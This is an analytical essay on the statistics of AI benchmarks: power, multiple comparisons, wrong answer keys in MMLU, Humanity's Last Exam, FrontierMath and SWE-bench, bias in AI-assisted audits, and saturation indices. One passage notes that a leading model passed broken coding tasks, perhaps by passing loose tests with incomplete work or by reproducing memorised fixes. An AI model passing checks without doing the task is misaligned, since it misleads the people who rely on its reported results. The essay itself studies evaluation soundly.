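The complaint that tests are too small for the claims based on them predates today's chatbots. Chandrahas traces it to two papers. A 2018 survey by Rotem Dror and colleagues found that papers in language processing routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), by Dallas Card and colleagues, showed that many of the field's standard test sets had too little power to detect improvements of the size that papers were claiming. Low power also distorts the published record,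 because when a test can detect only large gaps, the small improvements that reach significance on it are mostly ones exaggerated by luck.

The 2.8 formula is unreliable on a test as small as Tier 4. Suppose two models disagree on 4 of 41 problems, or about 10%. The formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 13.7 points, but models that disagree on 10% of questions can't be more than 10 points apart. The formula fails because it relies on a bell curve, which poorly describes an average that depends on four problems. The paired standard error has the same weakness. If one model solves all four problems and the other solves none of them, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 19.0 points. That interval excludes zero, which implies a significant lead, but the exact test gives p = 0.125.

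In the most favourable case, the stronger model solves every problem that the weaker one solves. To detect a difference, the stronger model must then solve at least six problems that the weaker one fails. With 41 problems, the true gap has to be about 19 points for this to happen in 80% of tests. If the true gap were ten points, it would happen in only about one test in five.

### How small a subset still ranks models correctly?

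Running a large benchmark can be slow and expensive, so some researchers use a micro-benchmark, a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined how often such subsets rank two models in the wrong order. They used stored results for 470 models on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test of 12,032 questions), BIG-bench Hard (5,761 reasoning questions) and the 448-question version of GPQA, and for 366 models on the older knowledge test MMLU. They built subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions using six methods. Two were forms of random sampling, and the other four used the results of up to 300 other models to pick informative questions.

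The researchers measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for a subset of its questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method of choosing questions reached 80% for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-bench Hard. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 10-question subsets ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 questions, several methods, including random sampling, exceeded 90%.

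Careful selection helped most on the smallest subsets. Ten questions chosen by the best method, Anchor Points, were enough to tell apart models more than about 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro. But telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, random sampling did about as well. This difficulty is clearest among models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. For 51% of pairs of models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 25 MMLU-Pro questions were unlikely to preserve the order.

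These results may look better than the power calculations because their 80% refers to a weaker standard. A subset ranks two models correctly if the better one scores higher by any margin, which happens 80% of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. Getting a significant result 80% of the time requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about eleven times as many questions for the same true gap. Yauney and colleagues also treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct, although it is only an estimate when the aim is to judge models on a wider supply of questions. Being right four times out of five may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but a company claiming publicly that its model beats a rival's needs stronger evidence.

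### Many models, one winner

Leaderboards usually compare more than two models. OpenAI's table gives GPQA Diamond scores for six, from 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 96.0% for Astra. An evaluator who tested all 15 pairs at the 5% level would find at least one significant difference more than a third of the time, even if all six models were equally good.

Holm's procedure corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.0033. The next must be below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. That comparison and all the rest count as not significant. The largest gap on OpenAI's list is 3.4 points, or about seven questions. If one model won all seven questions on which the two differed, p would be 0.016, which is significant for a single comparison but well above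 0.0033. Getting below 0.0033 takes at least ten wins without a loss. If these were single runs, no pair among the six models could be told apart after correction, whatever the question-by-question results. Most of the scores don't match a whole number of questions out of 198, so they are probably averages over several runs, which would improve the precision somewhat.

Larger tests have the same problem with smaller gaps. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 report, comparing all 36 pairs on 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant, including GPT-4o's deficit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three would have been significant if each had been tested alone. Chandrahas could not run a paired test because only total scores were public. Pairing would probably have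 sharpened the comparison, so Chandrahas regards three as an upper limit on the number of gaps that were not significant.

Picking the best of several models also inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best effort setting does. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and tests them all on 198 questions, and any two versions disagree on 20% of the questions. The top scorer will on average land about 3.5 points above the group's mean through luck alone. Correcting p-values doesn't remove this inflation, so the developer has to test the chosen version again, preferably on fresh questions.

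### When a model leads on many tests

A consistent lead across many tests can be convincing even when no single gap is significant. If a model leads by one standard error on each of ten independent tests, the combined lead is √10, or about 3.2, standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.002. Counting wins also works but is cruder. Winning six out of six tests gives a p-value of 0.031, the same as winning six out of six discordant questions.

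This reasoning assumes that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another, and that nobody chose the tests with the results in mind. A company's launch table may not meet either condition. Excluding the alignment tests, OpenAI gives scores for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 16 rows, and Astra leads on 14. If the rows were independent, that result would have a p-value of 0.004. But two of the rows are versions of one coding benchmark, FrontierCode, on which OpenAI ran Astra with an added message about how to write clean code. OpenAI also decided which tests to include. One of Astra's two losses is on an index compiled by an outside company, Artificial Analysis.

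Astra leads on all five coding tests in the table that have a score for Fable 5.1, but a different selection of tests gives the opposite result. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Astra leads the overall index by 166 to 164 and sets a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Adding more coding tests picked by the same company would not have revealed this, because they could share whatever favoured Astra on the first five. If two models have different strengths, the overall winner depends on how many tests of each kind are included.

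Counting wins also ignores their size. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a 164-question programming test and on the multilingual MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a 5,000-question mathematics test. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead is significant, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

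Pooled results are more trustworthy when someone other than the developer sets the rule for which results to include. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its standardised runs for eight models, using the best model from each developer that Epoch had also tested. No single discrepancy was significant, but Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so each comparison alone could easily have missed an exaggeration of 3 points. The developers' scores were higher for six models and lower for two, and were 0.7 points higher on average. If the eight errors are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average exaggeration is about −1.2 to 2.5 points, which is narrower than the interval of −3.1 to 5.5 for GPT-5 alone.

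## How often are the answer keys of expert tests wrong?

Error bars and significance tests are calculated as if the answer key were correct. If the key to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and the standard error doesn't reflect this. Writing more questions doesn't help, because if one key in ten is wrong, a test of 10,000 questions has 1,000 wrong keys. A label error is a question whose key is wrong, or whose wording or test code makes a correct answer count as wrong. Auditors who rechecked some of the best-known tests found flaws in anywhere from about 6% to more than 40% of the questions.

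### MMLU, checked by hand

MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Students helped collect its questions from free online sources. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. For each question, the experts checked in order whether the question was clear, the options were clear, exactly one option was correct, and that option matched the key. They also compared questions with their original sources when they could find them.

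Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 questions from each MMLU subject, and more than 9% of them failed one of the checks. Sampling every subject equally gives the smaller ones too much weight. After correcting for this, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions analysed. About a third had the wrong key, often on easy questions, and most of the rest were unclear. According to the key for one question, the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks was to send European and American army teams to West Africa. Many of MMLU's errors probably arose when questions were copied from textbooks and quizzes. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and their second half ended up as option A. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included.

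Removing the flawed questions changed some rankings. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all 100 questions and first on the 43 sound ones. With so few questions, each was worth 2.3 points, and closely matched models can easily change places. The paper also reports that GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on human sexuality once the flawed questions were removed, which must be a mistake. A drop that large is possible only if at least 84% of the questions were flawed, and even in virology only 57% were.

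### Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam from scratch, so copying errors should be less of a problem. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, still noticed errors when it tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. Its audit found that peer-reviewed research directly conflicts with the official answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes FutureHouse's write-up.

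Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the assessment covered 321 questions. FutureHouse's literature agent Crow and independent specialists assessed the answers. They found support in the literature for about half and classed about a fifth as "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depends on interpretation. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5.0 points for 321 questions, so FutureHouse must have calculated its 3.7-point margin in some other way. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the auditors.

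One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objects that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that a 2002 paper on noble gases doesn't count it as terrestrial matter. FutureHouse blames such questions on the incentives. Contributors had to write questions that the leading models would fail, and reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

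The exam's creators then checked a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. This conflicts with FutureHouse's result less than it seems to, because the two checks covered different questions and counted errors differently. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the creators saying that their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's approach. The lower end of FutureHouse's interval is 25.3%. Neither estimate covers mathematics, the largest subject in the exam.

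In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, mostly outside its Qwen language-model team, checked all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, keeping what each question was meant to test, and the in-house experts chose or combined the repairs. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 that the researchers could neither confirm nor fix.

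Most faulty answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for the main model to accept or reject. It asked what share of the draft the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences, but the correct answer in theory is exactly 1.

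The table shows accuracy on the exam's text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
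| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained a little more. The models' ranking on the full set stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 went from 7.1 points behind Gemini to 4.9. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

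These scores can also be used to estimate how many flaws affected scoring. The 1,143 repaired questions include some where only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect a model's score. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, dividing a model's gain on the full set by its gain on the repaired questions gives the share of questions with changes that affect scoring. For five of the seven models, this share is 26%. In these auditors' judgement, therefore, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty answer or faulty wording, not counting errors among the questions they left unresolved.

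### FrontierMath, from 1 in 20 to 42%

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, mathematicians had reviewed every problem once and a random subsample twice. The second reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues described this error rate as comparable to those of other major benchmarks, and promised more reviews and larger rewards for finding errors.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid, but wanted human reviewers to check them before it published new scores. The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors. The rate was 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4. Errors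 in Tier 4 were harder to repair, and Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems there, compared with 5 of the 300 in Tiers 1–3.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". That fits the high proportion of repairs, since one slip can give a well-conceived problem the wrong final number.

The first estimate may have been so low because some of the problems were added after the early reviews and were worse. The bar for counting something as an error may also have been higher in 2024. Bad luck in the choice of problems is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the second reviewers had checked only 20 problems. If 42% of all problems had errors and the reviewers caught every one, they would have found one error or none about 3 times in 10,000.

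The most likely reason is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors, though Epoch AI doesn't offer an explanation. Solving one of these problems takes a specialist hours or days, so a reviewer is more likely to read the author's solution than to solve the problem independently. Someone following the author's argument can easily accept the same mistake. The error rate found by a second review is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers notice. If 42% of the problems were already flawed in 2024, the reviewers noticed about one error in eight.

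By 2026 models could solve most of the problems, so their answers could also be used to check the key. A confident answer that differed from the key was a good reason to look at the problem again. In 2024, when no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, such a disagreement was not useful evidence of an error in the key.

Scores rose across the board on the corrected version, and the rankings stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the errors were spread evenly. When 42% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, every model's score is 58% of what it should be, which preserves the order and shrinks the gaps. The flawed problems contribute nothing to a comparison between models, so the original 350 problems could tell models apart no better than 203 sound ones. (Some of the 147 may have had milder faults that a model could get past, in which case the loss was smaller.)

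### Coding tests, where the key is a program

In coding benchmarks, the answer key is test code, which can be too strict and reject correct solutions or too loose and accept incomplete ones. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such problems from an earlier benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated subset.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Some tests required a particular way of writing the code, and others checked for functions that weren't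 in the task description.

The auditors found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they checked, or 59.4%. The Decoder mistakenly reported that figure as a share of the whole benchmark, which has 500 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because nobody checked the other 362 tasks. If a tenth of those were also flawed, the total would be about 24%.

Some of those 362 tasks are probably flawed, because an audit of failures can't find every kind of error. If a test is too loose, models pass it and the task never reaches the auditors. An overly strict test can also go undetected if a model has memorised the original fix, and OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. Fixing only the tasks that models failed can raise a score but never lower it, because models keep the points they gained from loose tests.

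OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers formed an opinion of each task before seeing the automated analysis.

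| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The engineers and agents differed most on loose tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. They assigned the same category of fault in about three-quarters of cases. OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed there.

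Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed loose tests with incomplete work, guessed what a strict test required, or seen the original solution in training.

### Why hard tests collect errors

Hard tests have so many errors partly because their makers keep only the questions that leading models fail. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 5% have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the makers remove 760 of them and keep 190. They also keep all 50 questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. The final test has 240 questions, and 50 of them, or 21%, have wrong keys.

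In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among the submissions and s is the share of sound questions that models solve, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The denominator is the share of all submissions that survive the filter. The better the models are, the fewer sound questions survive and the worse the result:

| Wrong keys among submissions | Models solve 50% of sound questions | 80% | 90% | 95% |
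|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% | 69% |

The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key. If they match one in five wrong keys, the share of questions with wrong keys falls from 21% to 17%. The calculation also leaves out the human review that follows the filter. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected no sound questions, the share would fall from 21% to 12%, still more than twice the share among the submissions.

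Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If each attempt had been a different question, 18.6% would have survived, and an error rate of 5% among the submissions would have become 27%. Working backwards, FutureHouse's figure of 29% would require only 5.4% of the submissions to be wrong, and the creators' figure of 18% only 3.3%, both ordinary rates of human error. The calculation is rough because contributors could revise a question and try it again, so there were fewer questions than attempts. Revision can also introduce errors, because a writer who keeps changing a question until the models fail it may stop at the change that made the key wrong.

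Some questions that passed the filtering were easy enough for the models to solve when Phan and colleagues retested them, because models don't answer the same way every time. The organisers deliberately kept these questions. Removing them would have made the exam look harder, and it would also have raised the share of wrong keys by leaving fewer questions with correct keys.

The same thing happens to any test as models improve, even if nobody filtered its questions at the start. Models learn to solve the sound questions, so flawed ones make up a growing share of those they still fail. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that models often failed. So when a leading model fails a question on an old test, the answer key may well be the problem.

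Filtering can't explain the errors in FrontierMath, however. When models solve less than 2% of the problems, rejecting the ones they solve hardly changes the share of errors. The errors more likely come from the difficulty of the mathematics, because a long calculation gives the author many chances to make a mistake and few people can check it.

### Do AI-assisted audits favour the models?

FutureHouse, Zhai and colleagues, Epoch AI and OpenAI all used AI to look for errors. This makes an audit affordable, but the systems that help correct the key are closely related to those that will be tested. This could bias the key towards the models' answers in two ways.

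In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 100 have wrong keys. A model with a true accuracy of 70% gets 630 of the other 900 right. On the 100 questions with wrong keys, it gives the true answer 70 times, the same wrong answer as the key 10 times, and a different wrong answer 20 times. Its score is 640, or 64%. Auditors then check every question where the model disagrees with the key, and they make no mistakes. They fix 90 keys, and the score rises to 71%. This is one point too high because the auditors didn't check the 10 questions where the model and the key gave the same wrong answer.

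The second problem could be larger. The auditors also have to review 270 questions where the key is right and the model is wrong. If they wrongly accept the model's reasoning in one case out of ten, they will change 27 correct keys to incorrect ones, and the score will reach 73.7%.

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose glass ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse concluded, with support from an independent expert, that this limit applies to vials and that the pharmacist should use an ampule immediately. It also found presentation slides that could mislead a reader into answering one hour, and believes that AI research tools often reach the official answer this way. A model misled by the slides would match the key, so an auditor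 would have no reason to check the question.

The results of *HLE-Verified* are mixed on whether the repairs favoured the models' answers. The models still failed about half of the repaired questions, so the experts clearly didn't just adopt the models' answers. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0 for the seven models. But the weaker models do surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1 gets 43% of them right and only about 24% of the rest. This could mean that the repairs drifted towards answers that models tend to give. It could equally be a result of the original filter. A question with a wrong key got past the filter however easy it was, so once its key is corrected, it should be easier than a question that got in by being hard.

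The models' stated confidence doesn't establish that the repairs were correct either. After the repairs, it matched their accuracy much more closely. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that the revisions improved the exam, since the models had been confident in answers that the old key wrongly marked as incorrect. But calibration would also improve if the auditors had changed the key to match wrong answers that the models gave confidently.

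The strongest evidence that AI reviewers don't flag too many tasks comes from SWE-bench Pro, where engineers who had first formed their own opinions judged more tasks to be faulty than the AI agents did. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an automated filter chose which tasks the engineers saw.

Stable rankings, like those on FrontierMath, provide little reassurance that an answer key isn't biased in the models' favour. If leading models tend to make the same mistakes, a key that marks those mistakes as correct would raise all of their scores without changing their order. Comparisons between models would still be fair, but the absolute scores would be too high. To measure this bias, an auditor can include a random sample of questions that the models got right. Where a model and the key disagree, the auditor can show experts both answers without saying which one came from the key. Gema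 and colleagues chose their MMLU questions at random within each subject, so their sample wasn't limited to questions that models got wrong.

### Questions without a single right answer

Some disputed questions don't have an error that anyone could correct. One in Humanity's Last Exam asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The official answer is nectar, and the question writer's rationale mentions several papers. FutureHouse couldn't find those papers, and found evidence against this answer in studies of related insects. An obscure paper may record a snakefly drinking nectar, but an expert who searched the literature would still have good reason to reject the official answer. One MMLU question asks about the level of corruption Ethiopians perceived in political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources of survey data give conflicting answers.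 MMLU's law questions assume American law but don't specify this.

Experts agree more in some subjects than in others about whether a question contains an error. Three of the MMLU annotators reviewed the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The 57% figure for virology depends somewhat on who checked the questions.

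The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound questions by mistake. If five reviewers check every question and one objection is enough to flag it, they will flag about 23% of the sound questions. If three objections are needed, they will flag about 0.1%. But a strict majority rule can miss an error that only one specialist knows enough to spot. The 18% and 25% figures for Humanity's Last Exam can therefore both be fair summaries of the same reviews. The exam's creators call their figure a rate of expert disagreement and note that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. The forum post calls it an error rate, which assumes that the dissenting experts were right.

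The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left uncertain are the largest collection of such cases. Some depend on unstated assumptions, and others need a specialist whom the team didn't have. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, the auditors marked about two-thirds or more of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain, but in mathematics and biology they could usually decide, and more than a third of the answers were wrong.

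Deleting every contested question would make the answer key more reliable, but it would also change what the test measures. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to fields where experts can settle an answer objectively, so removing the uncertain questions would leave the exam with a larger share of mathematics and a smaller share of humanities. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how a model handles questions on which informed people disagree.

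## What does it mean that a benchmark is saturated?

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new releases. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives saturation as the reason and still shows the old results, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%. People call a benchmark saturated when models have reached human level, when they have come close to the highest score the test allows, or when the best models score too close together to rank reliably. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

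GPQA reached the first situation well before the other two. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond subset, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The human score is usually given as 65%, which is what the expert validators achieved. In a post on an NYU website, GPQA's creator raises it to 74% by excluding cases where validators described how they had gone wrong. On Vals AI's list, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 65.4% and its later model o3 scores 84.1%. Today's leader scores 11 points higher than o3, so the test kept separating models over that whole range after o3 had passed both human figures.

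The human figure is also not directly comparable with the models' scores, because it covers the full collection and not just Diamond. Using the validators' score on Diamond instead would overstate human accuracy, because their answers helped decide which questions were included.

FrontierMath began in the third situation. When it launched in 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems, so the scores could hardly separate the best models from one another, although all were far below both human level and the ceiling.

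### A definition and an index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. Their definition leaves out human level, partly because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured. If the top scores are alike but not approaching the benchmark's apparent limit, they call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. In their slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

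To measure saturation, they take the scores of the best five models on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the noise in the scores:

SE(s)² = s(1 − s)/√n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. They calculate the standard error with the usual formula, but with the square root of n in place of n.

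On Vals AI's list, the top three models on GPQA Diamond score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. For the 0.75-point gap between the first and third, the formula gives R = 0.09 and an index of 0.99. If the formula used the number of questions, 198, instead of its square root, R would be 0.34 and the index 0.89. The study uses the top five models. The fifth scores 93.94%, three questions behind the first, which gives an index of 0.97 with the square root and 0.64 without it. The same leaderboard is therefore very highly saturated with the square root but only moderately saturated without it.

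Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and without it the largest would have tiny standard errors and very low indices. But large tests really are more precise. The table shows what would happen if the first and fifth models on Vals AI's list had earned the same scores on longer tests.

| Questions | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with n | Index with √n |
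|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 2.4 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | Almost 0 | 0.80 |

On 10,000 questions, nobody would doubt that the first model was better than the fifth, yet the published index would still report high saturation.

Putting n back into the formula doesn't solve the problem either. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, chance alone will typically produce a gap between the best and worst scores of about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. With n in the formula, the median index would be about 0.08, which is in the study's "low" range even though the models are equally good. With the square root of n instead, and 198 questions, it would be about 0.83. The square root therefore roughly compensates for comparing only the highest and lowest of five scores, but it compensates far too much on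 large tests. A better index would compare the spread of the five scores with the spread that chance would produce among equally good models answering the same questions.

The index also doesn't include the second condition of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues have no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they use the best model's score instead, and by that measure the best model is always at the ceiling. If the five best models solved between 1% and 2% of 300 very hard problems, the index would be 0.94. They acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores. In practice, the index measures stagnation, and readers have to look at the scores to see whether a benchmark is also saturated.

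### What the 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most taken from developers' reports on their own models or from highly cited papers. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same range, out of five. When they used three models instead of five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases, and most benchmarks that changed range moved to a neighbouring one. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many have passed a particular threshold.

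When the researchers considered all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions, n. As the table above shows, identical scores produce a lower index on a longer test. Longer tests do separate models better, but this follows from how standard errors are calculated and can be shown without a survey.

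The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Taken alone, this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but say their data can't establish the cause. A simpler possibility is that people wrote the older tests to challenge weaker models.

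The study found similar levels of saturation in public benchmarks and private ones, whose creators keep the questions secret. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list the protective effect of secrecy among the myths that the study disproves. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29 saturated ones, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time (31/60 × 30/59 × 29/58 × 28/57). Comparing the index values could be somewhat more sensitive than this count, but four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect.

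Private tests are still likely to saturate, because models can get better at a subject without having the test's answers in their training data. Nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 is private, yet OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on it.

The study also found no reliable difference in saturation between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still distort the comparison.

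### Why a test loses resolution near the top

A test separates models poorly near its ceiling even if its answer key is perfect. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, helps explain why. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest versions, these two numbers determine the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), and a fixed gain in ability adds a fixed amount to the log-odds on a given question.

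If the log-odds rise by a small amount δ, a score of p rises by about δ × p(1 − p). Dividing this rise by the score's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the size of the improvement in standard errors:

δ × √(n × p(1 − p))

The number of questions needed to detect a given gain in log-odds, δ, is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). At 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 97% it is 0.0291, so detecting the same gain takes about 8.6 times as many questions at 97% as at 50%.

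| Accuracy | Questions needed, compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 5.3 times |
| 97% | 8.6 times |
| 99% | 25 times |

For example, an improvement that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 takes a model from 50% to 60%, or from 97% to 98%. If each model gets its own random draw of questions, an evaluator needs about 385 questions per model to detect the first change with 80% power, and about 4,000 to detect the second. That is about 10.4 times as many, more than the 8.6 times for a very small gain, because this gain moves the improved model noticeably closer to the ceiling.

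Saturation can also be seen by counting the questions that still separate models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They had to drop 1,685 questions because every text-generating model gave the same answer, which was usually the right one. Their models ranged from very small to leading ones, and the share of questions that don't separate them would be larger among leading models alone.

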